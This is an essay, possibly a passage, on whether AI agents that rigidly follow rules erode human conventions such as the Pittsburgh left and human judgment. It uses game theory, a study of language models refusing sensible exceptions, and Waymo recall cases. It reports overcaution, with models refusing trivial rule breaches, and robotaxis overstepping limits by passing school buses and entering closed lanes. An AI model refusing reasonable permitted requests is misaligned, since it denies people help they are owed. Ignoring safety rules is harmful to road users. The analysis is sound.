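# Whether rigid rule-following by AI agents erodes human judgment and coordination

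## What the question asks and the argument behind it

The Pittsburgh left is a driving custom in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, in which oncoming traffic lets the first left-turning car go ahead when the light changes. Two lines of cars face each other at a red light with no left-turn arrow, one led by a driver signalling left and the other by a driver going straight. When the light turns green, the driver going straight waits a moment, often with a wave or a flash of the headlights, and the other driver turns. TribLive's *Pittsburgh Left seen by many as a local right* gives slammed brakes or a crash as the only outcomes if the driver going straight does not wait.

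Nobody knows who started the Pittsburgh Left. In a 2006 Pittsburgh City Paper column, *I'm still wondering about the Pittsburgh Left*, Chris Potter traces the custom to the city's layout. Many of the streets are older than the car, and hills, rivers and steel mills squeezed them further, leaving little room for left-turn lanes. One driver waiting to turn left can therefore hold up everybody behind. If the oncoming driver waits a few seconds to let that driver turn, both lines then move for the rest of the green. Potter adds that the system works only if both drivers know about it.

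Suppose some of the oncoming cars never hang back. This has been a practical concern in Pittsburgh since 2016, when Uber began testing self-driving cars there. Emily Duff Bartel of Uber told NPR, in *Pittsburgh Offers Driving Lessons for Uber's Autonomous Cars* (2017), that the fleet would not practise the custom: "We're following the rules on this one." Bryan Salesky, who ran a rival developer called Argo AI, took the opposite view in the Los Angeles Times' *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (2021). Salesky said that a self-driving car has to be aware of such local habits, and that cars that do not drive reasonably naturally will make people mad. By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were driving themselves around the city with a specialist still behind the wheel, according to WPXI's *Waymo’s autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh*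 (2026). A Pittsburgh driver who keeps meeting cars that never wait will presumably learn to wait for them. Will that driver also stop expecting the courtesy from other people, and stop offering it?

The same question arises outside traffic. An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world on its own, such as a robotaxi or a language model that makes purchases or handles insurance claims. A human claims clerk may accept a form that arrives two days late because the claimant was in hospital, but an AI agent that keeps strictly to the deadline rejects it. People who deal with such agents every day might get worse at asking for sensible exceptions and at granting them. In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) argue that a self-driving car is technically a kind of AI agent and that research on traffic can inform the study of other AI agents. Most of the evidence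 comes from traffic, but findings about drivers need further argument before they apply to an office, because two drivers usually meet once, for a few seconds, while a claimant may deal with an insurer for months.

### Rules, conventions, norms and judgment

A rule here means a written instruction with some authority behind it. For left turns, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Vehicle turning left* requires a turning driver to yield to any oncoming vehicle "so close as to constitute a hazard". It does not require the oncoming driver to go first. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* tells learners that the law gives nobody the right of way at an intersection, only settles who must yield, and that they should never insist on going first. So when an oncoming driver hangs back and the other driver turns early, only the turning driver breaks the yielding rule. An AI agent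 can disrupt the custom in either position, by declining to turn early or by setting off promptly on green.

An informal convention is an unwritten pattern that people follow because they expect others to follow it. The idea goes back to David Hume, whose example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without agreeing on one. The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in *Convention* (1969). He began with coordination problems, in which people's best choices depend on each other's and more than one combination would work. For example, people can drive on the left or the right, provided everyone picks the same side. For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when almost everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform given that the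 others do. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Some other regularity must also have been able to serve the same purpose. *David Lewis On Convention* (2020) rejects this as an analysis of the everyday concept, but only the mechanism matters here. Nobody has to enforce such a convention, because each person's expectation that others will comply gives that person a reason to comply, which in turn confirms the others' expectations. If those expectations disappear, nothing else sustains the convention.

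People who follow a norm, unlike those who follow a bare convention, think that others ought to follow it too, and they resent those who do not. Deppen (2022), in *The right and wrong of the Pittsburgh Left*, quotes a newcomer who kept trying to wave off the offered turn and found that this angered the drivers offering it. The quote comes from one anonymous Reddit post, but the anger fits a norm better than a bare convention, since a driver who merely predicted the turn would be surprised by a refusal but would have no reason to resent it.

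Judgment is the ability to see when a rule does not fit a case and to choose well without it. Following a custom also takes judgment. A good Pittsburgh driver does not offer the turn when a driver in a second oncoming lane may not know that the first lane has stopped for the turning car, or when a pedestrian may already have stepped off the kerb. Written rules often depend on judgment too, because even a strict rule-follower has to decide what their words cover. Readers of Potter's column disagreed over whether a car standing at a light is "oncoming". One held that it is not, which would make the custom legal, and another replied that oncoming traffic is still oncoming when a red light has stopped it.

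Conventions and judgment are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone take Lewis's starting insight to be that people need a distinctive social competence to solve coordination problems, and that this competence takes the form of convention when it rests on their experience of one another's flexible behaviour. If they are right, a population whose members stopped dealing flexibly with one another might lose a particular custom and also get worse at forming new ones.

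### What strictness is not

Rigid rule-following means keeping to the written rule even where most competent people would depart from it. Caution means accepting delay to lower the chance of harm, whatever the rule says. People often confuse the two, and self-driving cars make this easy because many of them show both. The Uber car NPR rode in never went above the speed limit, which is rule-following, and sat for three full seconds at stop signs, which is mostly caution. But a car that pulls away the instant its light turns green, while another car is already edging out to turn left, is within its rights without being cautious.

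Caution and strict rule-following also provoke different reactions. Barry Brown, who studies how people interact with computers at Stockholm University, collected 93 videos of self-driving and driver-assistance systems on public roads. Vice reported his worry that a car that always slows to avoid a collision could encourage other drivers to cut in front of it. Those drivers would be taking advantage of the car's caution, as they would with a timid human driver, so their behaviour would not be an effect of strict rule-following.

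Predictability is also distinct from following written rules. A bus driver who waves every left-turner through is predictable without following a written rule. A car that follows the rule to the letter is predictable only to people who expect the rule, and it would surprise a Pittsburgher who expects the custom. Deppen quotes the old driving-school adage "Be predictable, not nice", which has merit but doesn't establish which pattern drivers at a given junction should expect.

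### The chicken game

The chicken game is game theorists' standard model for two parties who each want to go first. Each gains if the other gives way, and both lose most if neither does. Drivers face this situation daily on narrow streets with parked cars on both sides. Christoph Killing, who worked on teaching self-driving cars to handle such streets, pointed out in TribLive's *Carnegie Mellon researchers teach autonomous vehicles to navigate narrow, car-lined streets* that no traffic rule decides who goes first there, so two vehicles with equal rights have to negotiate. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

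| | B goes | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −20, −20 | 4, 0 |
| **A gives way** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If both drivers always give way, each earns 1 per meeting. If they take turns going, each earns 4 at one meeting and 0 at the next, an average of 2. Taking turns is better whenever the payoffs for going and for giving way add up to more than twice the payoff when both give way, as 4 + 0 exceeds 1 + 1. This pattern is called alternating reciprocity, and later experiments on people and machines examine it directly. Drivers with no pattern have to guess, and they do even worse than drivers who always give way. The stable strategy is for each to go 3 times in 23, because neither can then gain by changing their own odds. Both then go at once in about 1.7 per cent of meetings, and the average payoff drops to 0.87.

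In Chicken, each driver would rather be the one who goes, so it is not quite one of Lewis's coordination problems. That conflict may be why a custom of this sort provokes anger and so becomes a norm. Still, expectations sustain the custom much as Lewis described, because each driver does best to do the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

Under the custom at the Pittsburgh light, drivers take turns going first, since the driver who turns left on Monday goes straight on Tuesday. The statute also spreads the first move around, because it gives it to the driver going straight, and over a year everybody is sometimes that driver. Judged by the table alone, law and custom are equally good, at 2 each. Any advantage the custom has comes from its effect on the queue behind the turning car, which the table leaves out.

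A mixture of drivers who follow the law and drivers who follow the custom does badly. Suppose a share *q* of oncoming cars follow the law strictly and always go, the rest follow the custom and always give way, and the turning driver cannot tell them apart. Turning early then earns 4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* on average, and waiting earns 1 − *q*. Turning early is better only while *q* is below 3/23, or about 13 per cent. Above that point a sensible driver waits for everyone, even though just above it about 87 per cent of oncoming drivers would have given way.

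The threshold depends heavily on the payoff when both cars go. If that payoff is −200 instead of −20, the threshold falls to about 1.5 per cent. If the strict car also brakes hard and well, so that the payoff is only −2, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. Strict cars would therefore damage the custom far more if they were not also cautious. If the turning driver can recognise the strict cars, say by the sensors on their roofs, there is no threshold, because the driver can wait for those cars and carry on as before with everyone else.

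### The argument in four premises

The worry that rigid AI agents erode human coordination and judgment comes down to four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. AI agents keep to written rules where competent people would depart from them.
2. People who deal with such agents change how they act.
3. The change carries over, so that people lose conventions or skills that they need with each other.
4. What they lose outweighs what strict compliance gains.

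The opening claim is only about the machines, and engineers can falsify it by building agents that apply rules flexibly. An agent can also fail in a way that only looks like strictness. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes Waymo's November 2026 recall, which partly concerned intersections where a police officer's directions override the posted signals. In those cases, the law itself requires departing from the signals.

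The least surprising of the four claims is that people change how they act around new devices, rules and partners. Psychologists call this behavioural adaptation, and its size and direction are still open questions. Adaptation can be sensible, as when a driver learns to wait for robotaxis.

The argument depends mostly on spillover from dealings with machines to dealings between people. The arithmetic above shows one way this could happen, when drivers cannot tell which kind of car they face. Lewis's account gives a reason it might last. The legal order at the light is also self-sustaining, so a period with many strict cars could move a city from the custom to the law, and the city might stay there after the cars had gone because no driver would have a reason to be the first to turn early again. However, people routinely keep separate habits for different partners, such as how they speak to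 a child and how they speak to a judge, and few mix them up.

Even a lasting loss need not be a bad one. In 2020 Pittsburgh changed the signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue, a junction notorious for the Pittsburgh left, where turning cars had made oncoming drivers and pedestrians wait through their own green and walk signals. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pittsburgh's newly redesigned intersection is decidedly anti-Pittsburgh Left* reported that pedestrians now get a three-second head start, then traffic going straight moves, and left-turning cars get a green arrow last. This better written rule does much of what the custom did, since turning cars still clear the junction, and it also takes pedestrians into account. On the other side, Potter's column cited a 1999 report in which Pittsburgh had the country's fourth-lowest death rate from aggressive driving. But that report attributed low rates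 to older cities' lower dependence on cars, so it is not evidence for the custom.

### A test for erosion

Erosion means a loss of convention or skill that shows when people deal with each other or when the AI is absent. If people change only how they treat the AI, that does not count. To find erosion, researchers have to measure behaviour before the strict agent arrives, while it is present and after it leaves. Erosion has occurred if behaviour settles at a worse level than it started, but if it returns to its starting level, people had only adapted. The test works equally well for other strict controls, such as a speed camera or a fine.

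Imagine that observers in four cities count how many of every 100 human drivers let another human driver turn left first. Robotaxis arrive in cities A, B and C and later withdraw. City D never has any.

| City | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 50 |

City A shows adaptation, because the custom shrank while the strict cars were on the road and came back when they left. In city C, drivers may have learned to expect nothing from a robotaxi, but they went on treating each other as before, so there was no spillover. City B looks like erosion, with a loss of 15. City D shows why a comparison matters, because the custom lost 10 there without any robotaxis, perhaps through new signals or new residents. If B would also have lost 10 without robotaxis, the strict cars account for a loss of only 5.

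Researchers who stopped at the middle column could not tell A from B, and a drop of 25 in both would look alarming. The timing of the last count also matters. If B was at 45 a month after the robotaxis left and at 58 a year later, most of the apparent erosion was drivers taking time to readjust. To measure judgment, the researchers would need a different test, such as giving claims clerks a batch of cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer and counting how many they catch without the AI agent's help.

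Often the agents remain in use. Researchers can then observe people who have dealt with them, in places or at hours where the agents do not operate, and compare them with similar people who have never dealt with one. This design is weaker because drivers who cross a robotaxi district every morning may differ from those who never do in ways unrelated to robotaxis.

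## How strictly AI agents follow rules

These measurements are worth making only if AI agents follow rules as strictly as the first premise states. An experiment with language models tests almost exactly this claim. The evidence on robotaxis comes from news reports and recall filings, and most of the failures they describe do not involve strict rule-following.

### Flour, pizza and torn shirts

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put ten small dilemmas to 13 language models and to 303 people in the United States, recruited online in December 2024. Each dilemma describes a policy and a case that breaks it by a larger or smaller margin. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In another, a pizza chain delivers within ten miles,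 and the caller lives somewhat further out. In a third, a shirt company takes back only shirts in their original condition, and the customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Each dilemma had six versions, for a total of 60 cases. Every participant saw one randomly chosen version of each dilemma, answered yes or no and gave a reason.

Most people bent the rules when the breach was small or the stakes were high. In the flour scenario, 92.3 per cent bought the flour at $10.01. 83.3 per cent would run a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead, and 79.1 per cent would give food stamps at once to a family whose monthly income was a dollar over the limit. When a customer lived 15 miles outside the pizza delivery radius, 90.6 per cent refused to deliver, but 59.6 per cent agreed when the customer lived only 0.01 miles outside it.

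The models mostly refused, regardless of the margin. OpenAI's models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases. Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5) did so in 58, Meta's (Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) in 55, and Google's (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite) in 48. All 13 models came out in 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them. The paper first circulated in 2025, and its current version, from April 2026, adds no newer models.

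These refusals show rigidity only in cases like the one-cent flour, where most people would have said yes. Nine in ten people would turn down a distant pizza order, so a model that turns it down is being sensible. Even some cases where most people would say yes are close. Two in five refused the customer who lived 0.01 miles too far away, so a model that does the same agrees with a large minority.

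The yes-or-no format probably makes the models look worse than they would in use. A shopper with a phone would text the friend. GPT-4o recommended more or less that in one of its refusals, concluding that the best course was to leave the flour and tell the friend about the price. Being asked about a single cent is irritating, but it wouldn't ruin the birthday. The participants also risked nothing by saying that they would run a red light, and DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may keep closer to policy than the general public does.

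The rates are also hard to compare. A human refusal rate reflects how much people disagree with each other. The researchers set ten of the 13 models to give their most likely answer every time, so the thousand requests they sent GPT-4o for each case are something like one opinion repeated a thousand times. A model that always sided with the majority would accept every delivery at 0.01 miles over the limit, and since 40.4 per cent of people refused, it would score as 40 points away from human judgment. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from consistency, but not the main part, because a model that sided with the majority would have bought the flour. Consistency still matters to customers. Someone whom one clerk turns away can ring back and hope to reach another, which isn't possible if the same model answers every call.

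DiSorbo and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's complaint that training has left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions", but this is weaker supporting evidence than it looks. Karpathy was talking about the "healthy dev process", and in programming an exception is an error that interrupts a running program. His remark seems to be about over-defensive code, which has little to do with the torn-shirt example.

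### Loosening a strict model

The researchers then tried to make the models more flexible. Telling them to use a particular ethical theory did little. When told to reason as a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, GPT-4o still did not buy the flour, but its reason was now that overspending might upset the friend. When it was told to think about virtue, its answer was that overspending by one cent would be a minor breach of integrity. Making GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning in steps before answering helped slightly, reducing the average gap between its refusal rates and people's from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

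Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) worked much better. The examples were the participants' own yes-or-no answers, with or without their reasons. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and the humans', in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| After training on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
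| After training on answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained with reasons, tested on other dilemmas | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The two columns are not quite comparable because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets as possible breaches of its usage policies, so the researchers could fine-tune GPT-4o on only four or five of the ten dilemmas. Including reasons in the training data made a large difference to GPT-4o, which learned to say things like "It's only a penny more", but Gemini did slightly better with bare answers.

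The bottom row matters most for the premise because it shows that a model trained only on the flour dilemma also became more flexible about late essays, bank loans and airline tickets. To test whether the models had simply learned to say yes, the researchers shuffled the sizes of the breaches and compared again. The fine-tuned models matched people much better when the sizes were in their proper order, so they had learned in part how people weigh the size of a breach. GPT-4o did so from as few as 50 explanations for a single dilemma.

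A method that needs fewer resources may have some of the same effect. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) calls the problem "rule-rigidity" and addresses it with a standing instruction that gives the model four steps: separate what the user wants from the rule it has received, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, compare the results of keeping and breaking it, and choose what to do. Khan tested the instruction on GPT-4o with 20 scenarios, having decided beforehand which answers counted as the human ones. With the instruction, the model gave the human answer in 19 of them. In one of those, it agreed to buy a $1,501.50 laptop on a $1,500 budget, which it had refused to do without the instruction.

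Without the instruction, GPT-4o matched Khan's answer key in 16 of 20 scenarios, although the same model refused almost everything in the larger study. The scenarios were different, and the answer key reflects one person's judgment rather than a survey of 303 people. Still, the result suggests that how strict a model looks depends a good deal on the questions. The instruction improved the score by three scenarios, too small a gain to support a strong conclusion. In the one mismatch that remained, Khan had marked "yes" as the human answer to a request that a home assistant switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. The model classed the rule against disabling safety devices as a hard constraint and refused, and Khan came to think the model's answer was better.

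*RULEBREAKERS*, a benchmark of reasoning problems, tests something that sounds similar, which is whether language models apply rules of formal logic even when the conclusion conflicts with common knowledge. Suppose that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she turns out not to be in Sweden. Formal logic lets us infer A from "A or B" and "not B", which puts Anne in Stockholm. Anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden would reject that conclusion. Most of the seven language models tested had mediocre accuracy on such problems and showed some tendency to apply the logical rule anyway.

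That is a mistake about where Anne is. No one has an interest in her being in Stockholm, and no authority stands behind the inference, so there is no reason to stick to it. A model that refuses to pay $10.01 has the price and the limit correct. It keeps to the limit, which can be the right thing to do, since somebody chose the limit and may have had reasons. A model could be very bad at one of these tasks and good at the other, so over-applied logic is poor evidence for the premise. But the benchmark does isolate a kind of failure that also occurs with robotaxis, in which a system misreads the situation and never gets as far as deciding whether to bend a rule.

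### From deferential to assertive

Waymo's cars were deferential at first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how a Waymo in San Francisco that reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver would let the other go first, and how it reliably made room for anyone trying to get around a left-turning car. Most of this was caution or courtesy, because no traffic rule requires a driver to give up a turn. The cars were closer to rigid when something blocked their way. One regular passenger sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

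By late 2025 Waymo had deliberately changed this. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped on a street with a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are also not supposed to obstruct traffic. A person would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

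The article also gives less flattering examples. In San Bruno, south of the city, two police officers watched a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Bindley also describes a lane change without a signal, and one resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop, although the company says its cars are designed to stop completely. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so nobody outside Waymo can tell which of these came from the new style and which were errors. The double yellow line case is clearer because Waymo describes it as a choice.

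However, the change in driving style made the cars more assertive as well as more flexible, and the two have different effects. The cars now accelerate hard the moment the light turns green, which is lawful but leaves no room for a Pittsburgh left. The same car can therefore become less strict about a painted line and more damaging to a convention about who goes first. Finding out how robotaxis affect a particular custom requires looking at how they behave in that situation, because a general score for strictness would not show it.

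Flexible driving can also go wrong, as it did with school buses that same autumn. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing, and a competent driver does not look for exceptions. Waymo explained its cars' failure to do so to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to Waymo, it had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and in August 2025 it released software that changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its fix was meant to stop the cars from putting the bus's progress ahead of the duty to stay still, in effect replacing a trade-off with a rule. In November 2026 NHTSA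 opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

### When the usual rules are suspended

Some of the most public robotaxi failures happened where an emergency, a road crew or a police officer had temporarily replaced the ordinary rules. Examined individually, most of them don't appear to result from rigid rule-following, though critics often describe them that way.

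In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stalled at junctions and added to the jams, and the company had to take them off the road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* counts the episode among Waymo's "significant knowledge gaps". Waymo's own account, published a few days later, suggests that the cars already had the relevant rule. They were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car would first ask remote staff to confirm its decision, a precaution from the service's early days, and with so many lights out the requests piled up. If that is right, the cars that asked were too cautious, and would have done better to follow the rule strictly by stopping, taking their turn and going.

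Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which a rigid rule-follower would have avoided. In April 2026 six drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and in May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began to return on 25 June. Eight more such incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo issued another update on 6 November to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but three of them entered a coned-off stretch a few days later.

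The best-known incident involved a rolling road block. Hogan explains that a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to stop traffic from passing, usually so that crews ahead can clear debris or deal with a crash. In November 2026, a Waymo tried to pass one and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Hogan was just as puzzled on first encountering a rolling road block, but slowed down anyway, reasoning that a police car swerving with its lights on probably did not want to be passed.

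This incident most resembles rigidity, because the car kept doing what it normally does behind slow traffic when everybody around it had understood that they should stop driving normally. But the car failed to recognize what the patrol car was doing, and a less rule-bound car that made the same mistake would have done no better. It was not following a written rule against good sense, since the shoulder is not a lane for overtaking and the police had every right to hold traffic back.

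Brian Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Within a week Waymo had suspended freeway trips across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo did not yet have a software fix for the closed-lane problem, so it kept the cars off freeways.

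The second recall covered junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the last signal still stands. The car had accepted the officer's authority but lost track of the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

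None of these failures is a clear case of rigid rule-following, but that doesn't show that robotaxis aren't rigid. Regulators order recalls and restrictions when cars do something dangerous or illegal. A car that waits four minutes behind a furniture van rather than cross a yellow line has broken no law, and no one will file a safety report about it. The kind of rigidity that might erode a custom would show up in complaints from passengers and other drivers, and Bindley heard such complaints about the older cars.

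### Fixed rules or trained judgment

Designers have to decide how much to settle in advance and how much to leave to the agent. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explained its choice in a constitution published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic says rules make a model's behavior easier to predict and violations easier to spot. Rules also reduce the need to trust the model's good sense and make it harder for a bad actor to argue the model out of its position. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and a model that applies them rigidly will sometimes defeat their purpose. Judgment adapts better to new situations but is harder to predict and check.

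Anthropic mostly favors judgment over strict rules, partly because training a model on one narrow behavior can change how it behaves elsewhere. For example, a model might be trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. It might generalize this into a view of itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave that way in other situations. The fine-tuning results offer some support for this, although they involve leniency rather than strictness. A model that learned to be lenient about the price of flour carried that leniency over to nine unrelated dilemmas.

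The company keeps absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as giving serious help to someone who wants to build a weapon capable of mass casualties. A single mistake in these cases would do so much harm that reliability matters more than getting a rare exception right. Waymo's correction for school buses follows similar reasoning on a smaller scale. A car that decides case by case whether to stop for a bus's flashing lights will occasionally decide wrongly, and that flexibility has almost no benefit.

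Most business policies fall well outside that category. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a company's instructions roughly as a new employee would, by assuming that there is a sensible reason for them even when the company gives none. Where the instructions did not foresee a situation, Claude should consider what the company would most plausibly want. This seems to mean that Claude should take back the torn shirt, as 72.7 per cent of the participants would have done, because a firm that refuses damaged returns presumably did not mean shirts that it had damaged itself. The exceptions study cannot show whether the guidance works in practice, because the Claude models in it are older than the document that contains the guidance.

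The firm might still prefer a strict agent. A returns desk that accepts every claim about a torn parcel will receive many such claims, and DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that rigid adherence may be better where exceptions carry serious legal consequences or affect a wider population. A retailer can also tell a flexible model to allow no exceptions. In that case, the strictness a customer meets is partly the retailer's decision, as it is when a human clerk has orders to stick to the policy.

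The first premise therefore holds for some agents at some times. It held for the language models of 2024 and 2025 when they were given a bare policy and a yes-or-no question, and probably for the Waymo that waited behind the furniture. Designers can change how strictly an agent follows rules by retraining a model, rewriting its instructions or updating a fleet. Waymo took less than two weeks to change how all 3,067 affected cars behaved around school buses. Human drivers who have learned what to expect from a robotaxi may take longer than that to notice the change.

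## Risk compensation: whether people take more risks when they feel safer

A driver who expects a robotaxi to stop for anything may take less care around it. This would be risk compensation, a form of behavioural adaptation in which people take more risks when they feel safer. It is the best-known reason to accept the second premise, that people who deal with strict AI agents change how they act. Economists and psychologists have argued about risk compensation for fifty years, mostly over seat belts, brakes and bicycle helmets.

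### How much of a safety gain people undo

People who discuss risk compensation often switch between three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that drivers adapt to a safety measure in some way. A stronger claim is that their adaptation cancels part of the measure's benefit. The strongest is risk homeostasis, which Gerald Wilde of Queen's University in Canada proposed in 1982. Wilde held that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature.

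There is good evidence that people adapt to safety measures. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, reviewed the literature and found that adaptation sometimes offsets the intended effects of these measures, both in how individuals drive and in accident rates. This is a much weaker finding than that people adjust their behaviour to keep their overall risk constant.

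Suppose a measure cuts the risk of each unit of behaviour, such as a mile driven at a given speed, by a share *r*, and people respond by increasing the risky behaviour by a share *k*. The remaining risk, as a fraction of the original, is (1 − *r*)(1 + *k*). If *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, the remaining risk is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so risk falls by 40 per cent instead of 50. With the same *r*, people would have to double the risky behaviour (*k* = 1) to cancel the benefit completely.

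If a safety measure cuts risk by a fraction *r*, people cancel the benefit completely only if they increase their risk-taking by a fraction *k* = *r*/(1 − *r*). The required increase is small for a weak measure and enormous for a strong one.

| Cut in risk (*r*) | Increase in risky behaviour that cancels it | Remaining risk if *k* is only 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.60 |
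| 0.8 | 400% | 0.24 |

The same 20 per cent response removes a fifth of the middle measure's benefit and makes the weak one harmful overall. A safety device that achieves nothing is therefore poor evidence for homeostasis, because the device may have been weak and people's response to it ordinary. If Wilde is right, the response has to grow with the strength of the measure, so drivers given a device that removes 80 per cent of the risk should become five times as reckless.

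Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. The death rate fell markedly for about 18 months and then returned to its earlier trend. Wilde thought the switch made the roads seem more dangerous, so drivers took extra care until they got used to it. But people are likely to be careful while they learn a new convention and to relax once they know it, whether or not they have a target level of risk. A constant target also does not predict the long-run fall in deaths per head on American roads, which was more than half between the start of federal regulation in the 1960s and 2012. The target itself may have fallen, but unless someone can measure it separately, that explanation makes the theory compatible with any death rate.

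### Safer cars and their drivers

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman examined published death figures alongside economic and other trends, and wrote in 1975 that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), the explanation was that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset any benefit to the people inside.

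Elsewhere, Peltzman wrote more cautiously that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" (*Regulation of Automobile Safety*, 1975). Some increase shows only that drivers adapted, but for the death rate to stay unchanged, the added risk would have to exactly offset the safety gains.

Robertson objected that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and the required vehicle designs. A reanalysis of Peltzman's data found many errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation. Later estimates vary widely. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran the same basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering gains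 were much larger. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the offset was large enough to matter, though they could not estimate it precisely. Most later work estimates the offset at less than half of the direct benefit.

Formula One is an exception. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, changes that made the cars safer between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to use any added safety to go faster, because their rivals will, whereas someone driving to work gains only a minute or two by speeding.

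Nearly all of these estimates come from totals for whole countries or regions, a weakness that *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* points out in earlier tests. Many other things change in a country over ten years, and each analyst has to decide which to allow for.

A trial with Munich taxis avoided that problem by assigning anti-lock brakes (ABS) at random. ABS keeps the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. It had done well in tests but was still uncommon. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes how the researchers gave some drivers cabs with ABS and others cabs without, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing the homeostasis prediction that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run because it does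 not change how much risk people accept.

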